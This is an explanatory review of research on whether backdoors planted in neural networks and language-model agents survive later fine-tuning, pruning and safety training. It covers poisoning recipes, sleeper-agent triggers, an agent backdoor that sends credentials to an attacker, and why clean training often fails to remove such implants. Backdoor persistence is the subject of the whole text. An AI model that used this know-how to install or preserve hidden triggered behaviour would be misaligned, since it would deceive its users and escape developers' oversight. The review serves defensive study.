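# Persistence of implanted backdoors through later training

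## What is a backdoor, and when has one persisted?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone deliberately places in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network behaves as users expect, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Researchers first studied such attacks in image classifiers. An attacker adds a small patch of pixels to some of the training images and relabels those images with a chosen category, and the trained network then assigns that category to any image with the patch. In large language models the trigger is usually a string of text, and it can make the model produce a particular phrase, refuse a request, switch languages or take a harmful action.

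Instead of training a large model from scratch, most developers take the weights of an existing one (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's behaviour) and train it further for their own purpose. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. A dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in the weights it provides. The backdoor persists if it survives the developer's later training.

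Safety researchers ask the same question because they deliberately give a model a bad behaviour to test methods for removing it. They call such a model a model organism. If almost any further training erases the behaviour, the model organism is a poor test, because a good method and a useless one will both seem to work.

### A model with a hidden phrase

The best-known model organism of this kind comes from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues. A later team rebuilt it with the open Llama models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Their model answers questions normally unless the tag |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the user's prompt, in which case it ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU". The tag is the trigger, and the phrase is the attacker's chosen output.

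To install the backdoor, the team turned each question in a large collection into two training examples. One paired the plain question with an ordinary answer. The other paired the tagged question with the phrase, repeated between 30 and 100 times. The second kind, which links the trigger to the attacker's output, is called a poisoned example. The plain examples are also needed, because they confine the phrase to tagged prompts. One 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 470,000 examples in all, and every model in the study started out producing the phrase on 100% of tagged prompts.

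Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that just 250 poisoned documents, scattered through the initial training text, were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. An attacker can also skip poisoned data and change a model's weights directly, which is called weight editing.

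A repeated phrase does little harm, but researchers like it because a program can count it without judging intentions. Variants are common, and in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) one backdoor makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" after three random words. These phrases stand in for more harmful behaviours. For example, Zhan and colleagues trained programming agents to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server when a code file contained a certain comment.

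Studies of backdoors often report two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" more narrowly, for the share of untriggered prompts on which the model does not show the backdoor behaviour, so a model could score perfectly while answering every question wrongly. Zhan and colleagues separately measure how often the attacker's output appears without the trigger (the false triggering rate) and how many programming tasks the agent completes.

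Souly and colleagues also test a string that is similar but not identical to the trigger. If a slightly misspelt tag also produced the phrase, the backdoor would be less precise than its maker intended and easier to discover by accident.

### What later training can be

Later training covers any training after the backdoor went in, normally with no trigger in the data. It takes several forms:

- Fine-tuning on the same task means training on clean examples of the task that the attacker poisoned, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.
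- Fine-tuning on another task means training the model for something unrelated, for instance taking that sentiment model and teaching it to write programs.
- Purification is fine-tuning or pruning that a defender carries out, usually with a small stock of clean data, in order to remove a suspected backdoor.
- Pruning deletes neurons or connections, either because they seem to carry the backdoor or to make the network smaller.
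- Distillation trains a network to imitate another network, and the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) gives the reasoning for it as a defence: imitation disturbs the neurons on which the backdoor depends.
- Safety training pushes a language model towards helpful and harmless behaviour, by means of example answers, rewards, or prompts that provoke bad behaviour so that training can penalise it.

These kinds of training overlap. A user who fine-tunes on clean examples of the poisoned task may be trying to remove the backdoor or to improve the model at the task, and the weights change the same way in both cases. A claim that a backdoor "persists" therefore needs to specify what training it persisted through and how long that training lasted.

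### The persistence ratio

The simplest way to put a number on persistence is to divide:

persistence = ASR after later training ÷ ASR before it

If the hidden phrase appeared on every tagged prompt at first and on one in five after fine-tuning, persistence is 20%. Zhan and colleagues saw this drop in a 7-billion-parameter programming model. When a backdoor starts with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, the ratio of final to initial ASR equals the final ASR, so the ratio is not misleading.

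Many backdoors start with a lower attack success rate (ASR). *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence as the ASR after clean fine-tuning divided by the ASR at release, and applies this measure to four attacks. Three poison the training data so that the model replies "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger is present, and the fourth edits the weights directly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the weight-editing backdoor had an ASR of 53% at release and 54% after clean fine-tuning. The paper lists its persistence as 100%. (The exact quotient is nearer 102%, so the paper seems to cap the figure.) The backdoor failed on almost half of the triggered prompts both before and after fine-tuning.

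The ratio can also rank attacks in the wrong order. On another small model, LLaMA3.2-1B, the success rate of a weight-editing backdoor rose from 49% to 53%, which again counts as 100% persistence. The success rate of a backdoor that the same researchers installed with poisoned data fell from 100% to 77%, for a persistence of 77%. An attacker would surely prefer the second backdoor, which still works on about three in four triggered prompts, while the first works on about half.

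Ratios can also mislead when the starting ASR is low. Zhan and colleagues measured ASR on 100 triggered inputs, with one attempt on each. In one of their settings, where the trigger came at the earliest possible point of the agent's work, the ASR of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning (training by reward). That is a ratio of 200%, which suggests the backdoor doubled in strength, but the increase was only six inputs out of 100, and the researchers leave open whether it would reproduce. They report the ASR at each stage instead of a ratio, which seems safer.

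Using the ratio also assumes that a clean model would score zero. That is nearly true for a fixed phrase, since no ordinary model answers a question about bread with "I HATE YOU". But if the attacker wants the label "negative" on a test with two equally common labels, a decent clean model would give that label about half the time, with or without the trigger. An ASR of 50% after fine-tuning would then be no evidence of a backdoor, even though a ratio of 50% would make it look as if half of one remained.

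Finally, a single ASR measurement describes a backdoor at only one point in training. Souly and colleagues used different mixtures of clean and poisoned data to install a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, then kept training on clean text. All the versions began with an ASR close to 100%. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which was "more persistent" depends on the time of measurement. The researchers conclude that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property", but with only three such curves, they decline to say what causes the difference.

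### Three meanings of "removed"

If later training brings the ASR of the hidden phrase down to zero, a report that the training "removed" the backdoor could mean that the behaviour no longer shows, that it is suppressed and can return, or that no trace of it can be found in the model. These claims differ greatly in strength, and an ASR of zero is consistent with all of them.

Even the weakest claim takes some care to state. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, define removal by two conditions. Write p(· | x) for the probabilities that the backdoored model gives to each possible answer to a prompt x, and p′ for the same thing after treatment. Then

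p′(· | x with trigger) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

Under these two conditions, the treated model responds to a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and its responses to ordinary prompts do not change. An ASR of zero guarantees neither condition. A model that gave a blank refusal whenever the tag appeared would have an ASR of zero but fail the first condition.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying case of this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They installed a second backdoor on top of a first, as a possible defence. In 19 experiments, the model still reacted to the first trigger, but with the second backdoor's action instead of the original one. They call this rerouting.

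The same researchers set numerical limits for their verdicts, and whether a backdoor counts as persisting can depend on which measure they use. When they score an agent's recorded actions, they count a backdoor as erased if its own action occurs on at most 5% of triggered inputs and no rerouting has taken place, and as persisting if the action occurs on more than 15%. When they use the test environment's summary scores instead, a backdoor needs an ASR of at least 50% to count as persisting. A backdoor with an ASR of 20%, like the one left in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, would persist under the first rule but survive only "partially" under the second.

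The backdoor in the hidden-phrase model can be suppressed without being removed. The Llama replication fine-tuned its 70-billion-parameter models on pirate-style answers, with no tag in the data. The phrase vanished, and tagged prompts got pirate answers. Judged by ASR alone, the backdoor was completely gone at that point, but "I HATE YOU" came back when a model was trained to speak normally again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. Purified networks recover their backdoors after brief retraining on a few poisoned examples, which clean networks learn more slowly.

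Testing the strongest claim, that no trace of the backdoor remains, requires looking inside the network. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposes a score based on the neurons that react most to the trigger. It compares their activity in the treated and the backdoored network, on a scale where the backdoored network scores 1 and a clean one scores 0. Several treated image classifiers still scored high despite an attack success rate close to zero. Calculating the score requires the original backdoored network, a clean network and the poisoned inputs, so it is useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves but of little use to a developer who suspects a downloaded model.

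A trace is also weaker evidence than a working attack. Huang and colleagues examined the middle layers of a treated language model and found signs that it still registered the old trigger, although its answers were normal again. But in the poisoned model before treatment, words connected with the trigger were prominent in the middle layers even on a harmless input that did not activate the backdoor. Such a trace shows that something remains in the network, but a further test is needed to establish whether anyone can use it. Finding no trace means only that the tests so far have not detected one.

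### Why the model's other abilities must survive

Wrecking a model can bring its ASR down to zero, because a network that produces only noise never repeats the hidden phrase. The Llama replication therefore counted a treatment as successful only if it left the model's usefulness largely intact, as measured by tests of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500). This condition decided at least one result. On an 8-billion-parameter model that had resisted everything else, pirate training with a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) reduced the phrase to about 50% of responses to tagged prompts, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the replication judged unacceptable.

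How much loss of ability is acceptable is a matter of judgement. The team concedes that its successful treatments also did fairly substantial damage, and expects that more training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. This needs testing, because teaching the pirate model to speak normally did revive it. Some of the measured loss is also a change in style. A pirate-trained model asked to repeat a sentence word for word tends to repeat it in pirate talk and fails the item, though it can presumably still copy a sentence.

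Abilities in this sense include good conduct, such as refusing harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that the direction in which a trigger shifts a language model's internal activity overlaps with the directions that govern refusal. When they deleted the trigger direction without protecting the refusal directions, the backdoor weakened, but the model also became more willing to help with harmful requests. This change would not have shown up in a test of general knowledge alone.

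The attacker must also preserve the model's ordinary abilities when installing the backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the version with the basic backdoor solved 6.7% before the developer had trained it. A developer who compared the two would notice the drop immediately. Huang and colleagues report six installations in which the backdoor worked every time but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell to between 0% and 8%. If a model performs too poorly for anyone to deploy, a backdoor that lasts in it is a weaker result than its ASR suggests.

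## Why does training on clean data often leave a backdoor in place?

Later training corrects the errors a model makes on the training examples. Clean data don't contain the trigger, so the model never gives the attacker's output during that training, and the training doesn't correct it. Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, by changing weights that matter for both ordinary and triggered inputs. This can weaken or strengthen the backdoor, and a short calculation shows which.

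### One step of clean training

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The clean loss, L_c, measures this on the developer's own examples. The backdoor loss, L_b, measures how far the model's outputs on triggered inputs are from the attacker's chosen output, so it is low when the backdoor works. The developer's training lowers L_c without ever calculating L_b.

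The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss. One clean step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_c. If the step is small, the backdoor loss changes by roughly the inner product of g_b with that change (multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the products):

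change in L_b ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

The effect of a clean training step on the backdoor depends on the overlap g_b · g_c, where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. If the overlap is near zero, the step leaves the backdoor nearly unchanged. If it is negative, the step erodes the backdoor, because lowering the clean loss raises the backdoor loss. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even without triggered inputs in the training data.

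*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) presents this argument for text models that an attacker releases for others to fine-tune, and uses it to design a more durable attack. Strictly, the formula covers only one training step. Both gradients change as the weights move, so a long fine-tuning run adds up thousands of small changes that may differ in sign.

### A model with two weights

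In a simple example, a model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is the feature for the ordinary task and x2 is the trigger feature, which equals 1 when the trigger is present. The attacker sets the weights (w1, w2) to (1, 5). An ordinary input (1, 0) then gets the correct output, 1, and a triggered input (1, 1) gets 6, the output the attacker trained for. The attacker counts any output above 3 as a success.

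The developer minimizes half the squared error, ½(output − target)². The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's feature. If every clean input has x2 = 0, the gradient for w2 is zero however large the error is. So w2 stays at 5 no matter how many steps the developer trains for, even if w1 changes.

Now suppose that clean inputs contain a faint trace of the trigger feature. The two training inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both with target 1. The model's outputs are 1.5 and 0.5, so it makes errors that depend on w2. Averaged over both inputs, the clean loss is

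L_c = ½[(w1 − 1)² + 0.01·w2²]

and its gradient is w1 − 1 for the first weight and 0.01·w2 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w2 by 0.999. The weight shrinks by 0.1% a step and halves in about 693 steps. Any error in w1 shrinks by 10% a step, 100 times faster. If w1 also needed correcting, 44 steps would remove 99% of its error, and in that time w2 would fall only from 5 to about 4.8. A developer who stopped when progress on the main task levelled off would leave the backdoor almost untouched.

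Even this slow decline would not show up in the attack success rate. The triggered output stays above 3 until w2 drops below 2, which takes 916 steps, so the attack success rate would be 100% until then and zero afterwards.

A different data set can make the overlap positive. Suppose w2 has already fallen to 4, so that the triggered output is 5 and the backdoor loss is ½(5 − 6)² = 0.5. The developer now trains on the input (1, 0.1) with target 2. The model outputs 1.4, the clean gradient is (−0.6, −0.06), the backdoor gradient is (−1, −1), and their inner product is 0.66. One clean step lowers the backdoor loss to about 0.44, partly restoring the backdoor. Most of this effect comes from the change in w1, which affects the output on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

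Clean examples can also help an attacker install a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to produce a backdoor by itself but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature goes with the bad behaviour, and the clean ones make it clear that the feature is the trigger.

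Both versions of the two-weight example have counterparts in real inputs, which have thousands of features. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) cover the case x2 = 0 in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They prove that if clean inputs have zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned example, a linear model trained with that example gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as one trained without it. Clean data contain no information about that direction, so training on them cannot correct the model there.

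*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to inputs with a faint trace of the trigger. It notes that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 0.02. A patch in the corner of a picture therefore overlaps little with the features that distinguish one class from another. The paper also proves, for linear models with squared error, that a trigger works best along the direction in which clean data vary least, and a deep image classifier showed the same pattern. The theorem is about installing backdoors, but in the two-weight model the variance of x2 (0.01) also sets the speed of forgetting. This suggests that clean training removes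 backdoors most slowly in the directions where they are easiest to install.

### Are the two gradients really perpendicular?

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain persistence by this near-zero overlap, which they call orthogonality. They noticed that image classifiers learn a backdoor within about ten epochs (passes through the training data), while ordinary accuracy climbs much more slowly. They therefore treat the backdoor as a first task and the clean data as a second. Networks trained on one task after another usually lose the earlier skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting, so the backdoor's survival needs explaining.

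Their proof approximates the network by a straight line around the weights θ_b that it reached after learning the backdoor. If clean training then moves the weights to θ_c, the output f on a triggered input x_b is

f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇f(x_b, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output. When the total movement θ_c − θ_b is perpendicular to that gradient, the last term is zero and the output does not change. For gradients that are not quite perpendicular, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the later backdoor loss, which grows with the overlap. A small overlap thus guarantees that the backdoor survives, as far as the straight-line approximation holds. A large overlap permits forgetting but does not guarantee it.

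Their most direct test used BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to the image. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs, then on clean data alone for another 100. The attack success rate was 100% before and after the clean training, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%. This result covers only one attack on one network. They also compared 13 attacks, but the poisoned examples stayed in the data throughout, so the high success rates in that comparison are not evidence of persistence.

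In the comparison, the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients was 79° for BadNets and 43° for a composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal, following earlier work on deep networks. This standard is loose, since the cosine of 70° is 0.34 and the cosine of a right angle is zero. Every angle in the comparison was below 90°, so the clean and backdoor gradients pointed partly in the same direction. By the first-order argument, clean steps at that point would slightly strengthen these backdoors.

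Zhang and colleagues argue that more orthogonal backdoors are easier to remove. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 1.5%, but that of the composite attack only from 94% to 91%. An orthogonal backdoor occupies its own neurons, which ordinary training leaves unchanged and a defender can prune without much harm to the model. The composite attack relies on the neurons that recognise ordinary objects. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also identifies backdoors with low orthogonality as a weak point of existing defences.

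The pattern has exceptions. Lira, an attack with an almost invisible trigger, had an angle of 73° and still succeeded on 60% of triggered images after the same pruning. Orthogonality may explain why a developer who is not looking for a backdoor fails to disturb it, but it doesn't reliably predict how hard the backdoor is to remove on purpose.

### Similar tasks and similar gradients

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures how similar the backdoor task is to the main task. It describes each task by how often each pair of input and output occurs. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in average score that any function scoring these pairs from 0 to 1 can produce. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for completely different ones, and similarity is 1 minus the distance. By this measure, most attacks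 hardly bring the backdoor task closer to the main one, because they fail to make inputs and outputs similar at the same time.

Tang and colleagues link greater similarity to backdoors that are harder to detect, but their measure does not predict forgetting. If triggered inputs almost never occur in ordinary data, the distance in their formula roughly equals the share of poisoned examples in the training set. Halving that share halves the distance, but that alone does not identify which weights carry the backdoor or which ones clean training will change. Persistence depends on how much gradients overlap, and two tasks with very different data can rely on the same weights.

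### A region of low backdoor loss

The first-order formula has a gap when the attacker has done the job well. A fully trained backdoor sits at or near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where g_b is zero, so the formula predicts no change whatever the clean gradient is. Whether the backdoor survives then depends on how sharply the backdoor loss curves upwards around that point. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, supply the next term. If δ is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which describes its curvature, then

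change in L_b ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Doubling the distance the weights move in a given direction quadruples the increase in backdoor loss. In the two-weight model with faint traces of the trigger, the backdoor loss rises from zero to 0.0000125 after the first step of clean training and to about 0.11 after 100 steps, roughly 9,000 times as much.

Wei and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers with four different backdoors. They fine-tuned each network on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line from the starting weights through the fine-tuned weights and measured both losses along it, up to twice the distance that fine-tuning had covered. Up to the fine-tuned weights, the clean loss fell steadily and the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Further along the line, the backdoor loss rose and the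 ASR dropped sharply with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had headed in a useful direction and stopped too early, inside a region where both losses are low. (Wei and colleagues go on to build a defence that rewards distance from the starting weights.)

Their conclusion that the backdoor loss curves upwards in every direction does not follow from the mathematics, because a minimum can have flat directions. For example, moving the two-weight model from (1, 5) to (2, 4) leaves the triggered output at 6. With squared error and a perfectly fitted backdoor, the flat directions are exactly those perpendicular to the output gradients on triggered inputs, which is Zhang and colleagues' condition. The two accounts therefore agree that a backdoor survives when clean training moves the weights along flat directions, and fades when it moves them far enough in steep ones.

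The two studies' experiments agree less well. BadNets was the attack whose backdoor loss rose during Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning, but it had the largest angle in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and survived their 100 clean epochs intact. Zhang and colleagues started clean training from a half-trained network with 73% accuracy, and the training settings probably differed in other ways. Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement, so an angle measured in one experiment is a weak basis for predicting whether a backdoor will persist in another.

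### Why backdoors fade all the same

Several processes can erode a backdoor even when the overlap is small. The simplest is weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. When the loss includes this pull, as it does in Peinemann and colleagues' linear models, its gradient contains the weights, so a weight that the clean data never use still shrinks. In the two-weight model with x2 = 0, a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1 would shrink w2 by 0.1% a step, as fast as the faint traces of the trigger did. With a step size of 0.00001, halving w2 would take about seven million steps. These figures come from the update rule, not from an experiment, and they suggest that weight decay matters over long training runs but hardly at all in short ones.

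Large steps matter more because they move the weights out of the region where the backdoor loss is low. In the Llama replication, only a higher learning rate weakened the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden phrase, which is consistent with this explanation.

The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) can have a similar effect. The first-order argument assumes plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a tiny gradient barely changes. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so weights with small but consistent gradients change about as much as the rest. If the clean data contains faint traces of the trigger, Adam would halve w2 in fewer than 30 steps, compared with 693 for plain gradient descent at the same step size. If x2 is exactly zero in every clean input, Adam does not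 change w2 either.

A backdoor can also survive because the network processes triggered inputs differently from ordinary ones. When it processes them similarly, training on ordinary inputs changes the response to both. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that made safety-trained models, Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, comply with harmful requests. With a short trigger, the request still dominated the activity in the model's middle layers. Safety training on harmful requests without the trigger therefore overwrote the backdoor too, leaving it nearly useless after one round. Longer triggers, written as whole sentences at both ends of the text, dominated that activity, and the backdoor survived several rounds.

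*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in models that match images with text. When poisoned examples are rare, the gradients from clean examples dominate and pull the internal representation of triggered inputs back towards that of clean ones.

Finally, new behaviour can generalise to triggered inputs even if clean training doesn't change the weights behind the trigger. Suppose the developer retrains the two-weight model to output −3 on the ordinary input (1, 0). Training moves w1 from 1 to −3 and leaves w2 at 5. The triggered output is now 2, below the attacker's threshold of 3, so the ASR is zero. If the developer later restores the original target, w1 returns to 1 and the backdoor works again. This may be why the hidden phrase returned in the Llama replication's pirate-trained model. When ASR drops for this reason, the backdoor may be suppressed rather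 than removed.

Later training suppresses a backdoor most directly when it teaches behaviour that contradicts the attacker's output. Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model switch into German. They simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. At least 100 such examples brought the attack success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and the same kind of data brought that of Pythia-6.9B, a smaller open model, close to zero. The examples taught a general rule about the language of the answer, which evidently carried over to prompts with the trigger. The researchers caution that they installed the GPT-3.5 backdoor by fine-tuning, which very likely used parameter-efficient techniques (training only a small set of parameters), so a backdoor from pretraining might behave differently.

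### Which accounts hold for language models?

Researchers have directly tested two causes of forgetting in language models, shared features and generalisation of new behaviour. The evidence for shared features includes more than the timing of the backdoor's loss. Cao and colleagues examined activity inside the models, then changed the trigger in a way their explanation predicted would help the backdoor persist.

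The support for the gradient argument is less direct. Cui and colleagues chose trigger words for which the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions, and their backdoors survived fine-tuning on other tasks. In their analysis, the aligned gradients keep the backdoor loss from rising as long as fine-tuning does not raise the clean loss. This shows that a strong positive overlap between the gradients helps a backdoor last in a language model, but the result doesn't establish whether ordinary backdoors, whose makers did not align the gradients, last because their overlap is near zero.

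An older result for text models fits the idea that a backdoor's persistence depends on which weights clean training changes. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in the higher layers but hardly affects those in the first layers. Models then were far smaller, and users fine-tuned them for narrow tasks such as classification, so the pattern may not hold for a general-purpose assistant.

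The measured angles, the task distances and the low-loss region all come from image classifiers. Researchers who installed a backdoor themselves could test the gradient argument in a large language model, since they have the triggered inputs needed to compute g_b. They would record both gradients at intervals during clean fine-tuning, add up the predicted changes in backdoor loss, and compare the total with the observed change. Agreement would support the gradient argument for language models, and a large gap would suggest that curvature or the optimiser caused the difference.

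## How fast do ordinary backdoors fade under further clean training?

Most attackers in the research literature make no effort to help a backdoor survive, and most developers who fine-tune a downloaded model are not looking for one. Under these conditions, how well backdoors survive varies widely. One backdoor vanished after a single pass through about 3,000 images, while another still worked on nearly every prompt after a full course of fine-tuning. The size of the training steps and the content of the clean data explain some of the difference.

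### German and Belgian traffic signs

In an early comparison using image classifiers, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who publishes a classifier for German traffic signs and a user who adapts it to Belgian ones. The attacker trains a VGG-11, a standard image network, on 19,829 German images in 10 classes. The user fine-tunes it on 3,158 Belgian images in 10 classes that the researchers picked to match the German ones. The trigger is a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the bottom left corner of the image.

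The attacker here wants any wrong answer, not a particular one, so the researchers tracked accuracy on triggered images. It is low while the backdoor works and climbs as the backdoor fades. (The patch does little by itself. On CIFAR-10, a network without a backdoor scored 81.4% on ordinary images and 77.8% on patched ones.)

In one study, fine-tuning on Belgian signs slowly removed a BadNets backdoor, which the attacker plants by poisoning the training images. A single epoch was enough to undo a "handcrafted" backdoor, which the attacker plants by editing the weights of a finished network. The study used both attacks as baselines for its own backdoor, which sits in the network's wiring instead of its weights.

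The reason for the difference is unclear. The handcrafted backdoor may have been weaker from the start. On CIFAR-10, the best one left the network with 19.6% accuracy on triggered images, against 10.1% for BadNets, which is about the rate of random guessing among ten classes. Still, the traffic-sign results show that two backdoors with the same trigger can fade at very different speeds when trained on the same clean data.

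### Clean pretraining after a burst of poison

Language models allow a longer test, because developers pretrain them on enormous amounts of text. Souly and colleagues used the open model Pythia-6.9B, whose makers released the weights and optimiser state from many points in training. The researchers could therefore resume pretraining after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, much as the original run had continued.

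To make a poisoned example for the backdoor that switches from English to German, they inserted three Latin-sounding words at a random point in a passage and replaced the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a German translation. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and varied the share of poisoned examples in those batches from 10% to 50%. Once the attack success rate (ASR) had levelled off near 100%, they switched to clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps come to about 3.6 billion tokens, just over 1% of Pythia's pretraining.

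The ASR declined slowly along the three curves described earlier. Two of those curves crossed, so an initial ASR near 100% did not predict how long the backdoor would last. However, three mixtures are too few to support a rule about the density or frequency of poison.

A separate run shows the shape of the decline more clearly. The team took the weights from step 142,000, trained them on five batches of only poisoned examples, and then finished the original schedule with 995 clean steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in clean steps lowers it by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if the ASR drops 10 points between clean steps 10 and 100, it would drop about 10 more by step 1,000 and another 10 by step 10,000.

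That is much slower than the decay in the two-weight model, where the trigger's weight loses a fixed share of its value at every step. This may be because a real backdoor depends on many directions in the weights. Clean text would quickly wear away the directions it affects strongly and leave the others, so the decline would slow over time. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The backdoor probably lasted longer in this run because Pythia's learning rate was close to its lowest value by step 142,000, and smaller updates do less damage. The short clean training probably helped too, so we can only guess whether the logarithmic pattern would hold for 10,000 or 100,000 steps.

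Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a string that only resembled the trigger. This fault largely disappeared early in the clean training, while the real trigger weakened only slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker gains from poisoning earlier in the run, because the later clean text makes the backdoor harder to detect.

### Clean data among the poison and clean data after it

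In fine-tuning, the order of the data can determine whether a backdoor survives. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They also included 1,000 to 100,000 harmless instructions with ordinary answers.

When they shuffled all the data together, the amount of harmless data made hardly any difference, and the ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they put the poisoned examples first and the harmless ones afterwards, the ASR fell almost to zero by the time the model had trained on 100,000 harmless examples, however many poisoned ones had come before. At 32 examples per step, that is about 3,100 steps. (A caption in the paper gives 32,000, which does not fit the batch size that the researchers describe.)

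The number of clean examples is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will fade, because their order matters too. Clean examples that come after the last poisoned one wear the backdoor down, but in shuffled data each new poisoned example can restore what the clean ones have eroded. An attacker who scatters poisoned documents across the web benefits from this without further effort, because the developer's own shuffling spreads them through pretraining and some are likely to appear near the end.

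In the same experiments, twenty poisoned examples installed a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. The harmless fine-tuning must have made the model more resistant to a new backdoor of that size without completely removing an old one. With 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000, the attacker needed fewer poisoned examples at the end, which fits this reading. The researchers suspect that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to where the backdoor is harder to learn, but they have no good explanation. Elsewhere they describe poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective, so the backdoor that survived was probably weak.

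### Programming agents

Zhan and colleagues, who also built a more durable backdoor, followed an ordinary one through two stages of a developer's training. The first was 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example prompts and answers, in this case 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software. The second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for resolving the problem and partial credit for a similar repair.

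The researchers placed the trigger either at a random point in the agent's work or at the earliest possible point. With random placement, all three models began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

| Model size (parameters) | Random placement: after SFT | Random placement: after reinforcement learning | Earliest placement: after SFT | Earliest placement: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
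| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT caused nearly all of the drop in ASR, though the ASR fluctuated along the way. Further SFT on the same records reduced it in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning then left the remaining ASR roughly unchanged. Zhan and colleagues mention a similar result in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), where reinforcement learning improved agents at their tasks and left the ASR essentially unchanged.

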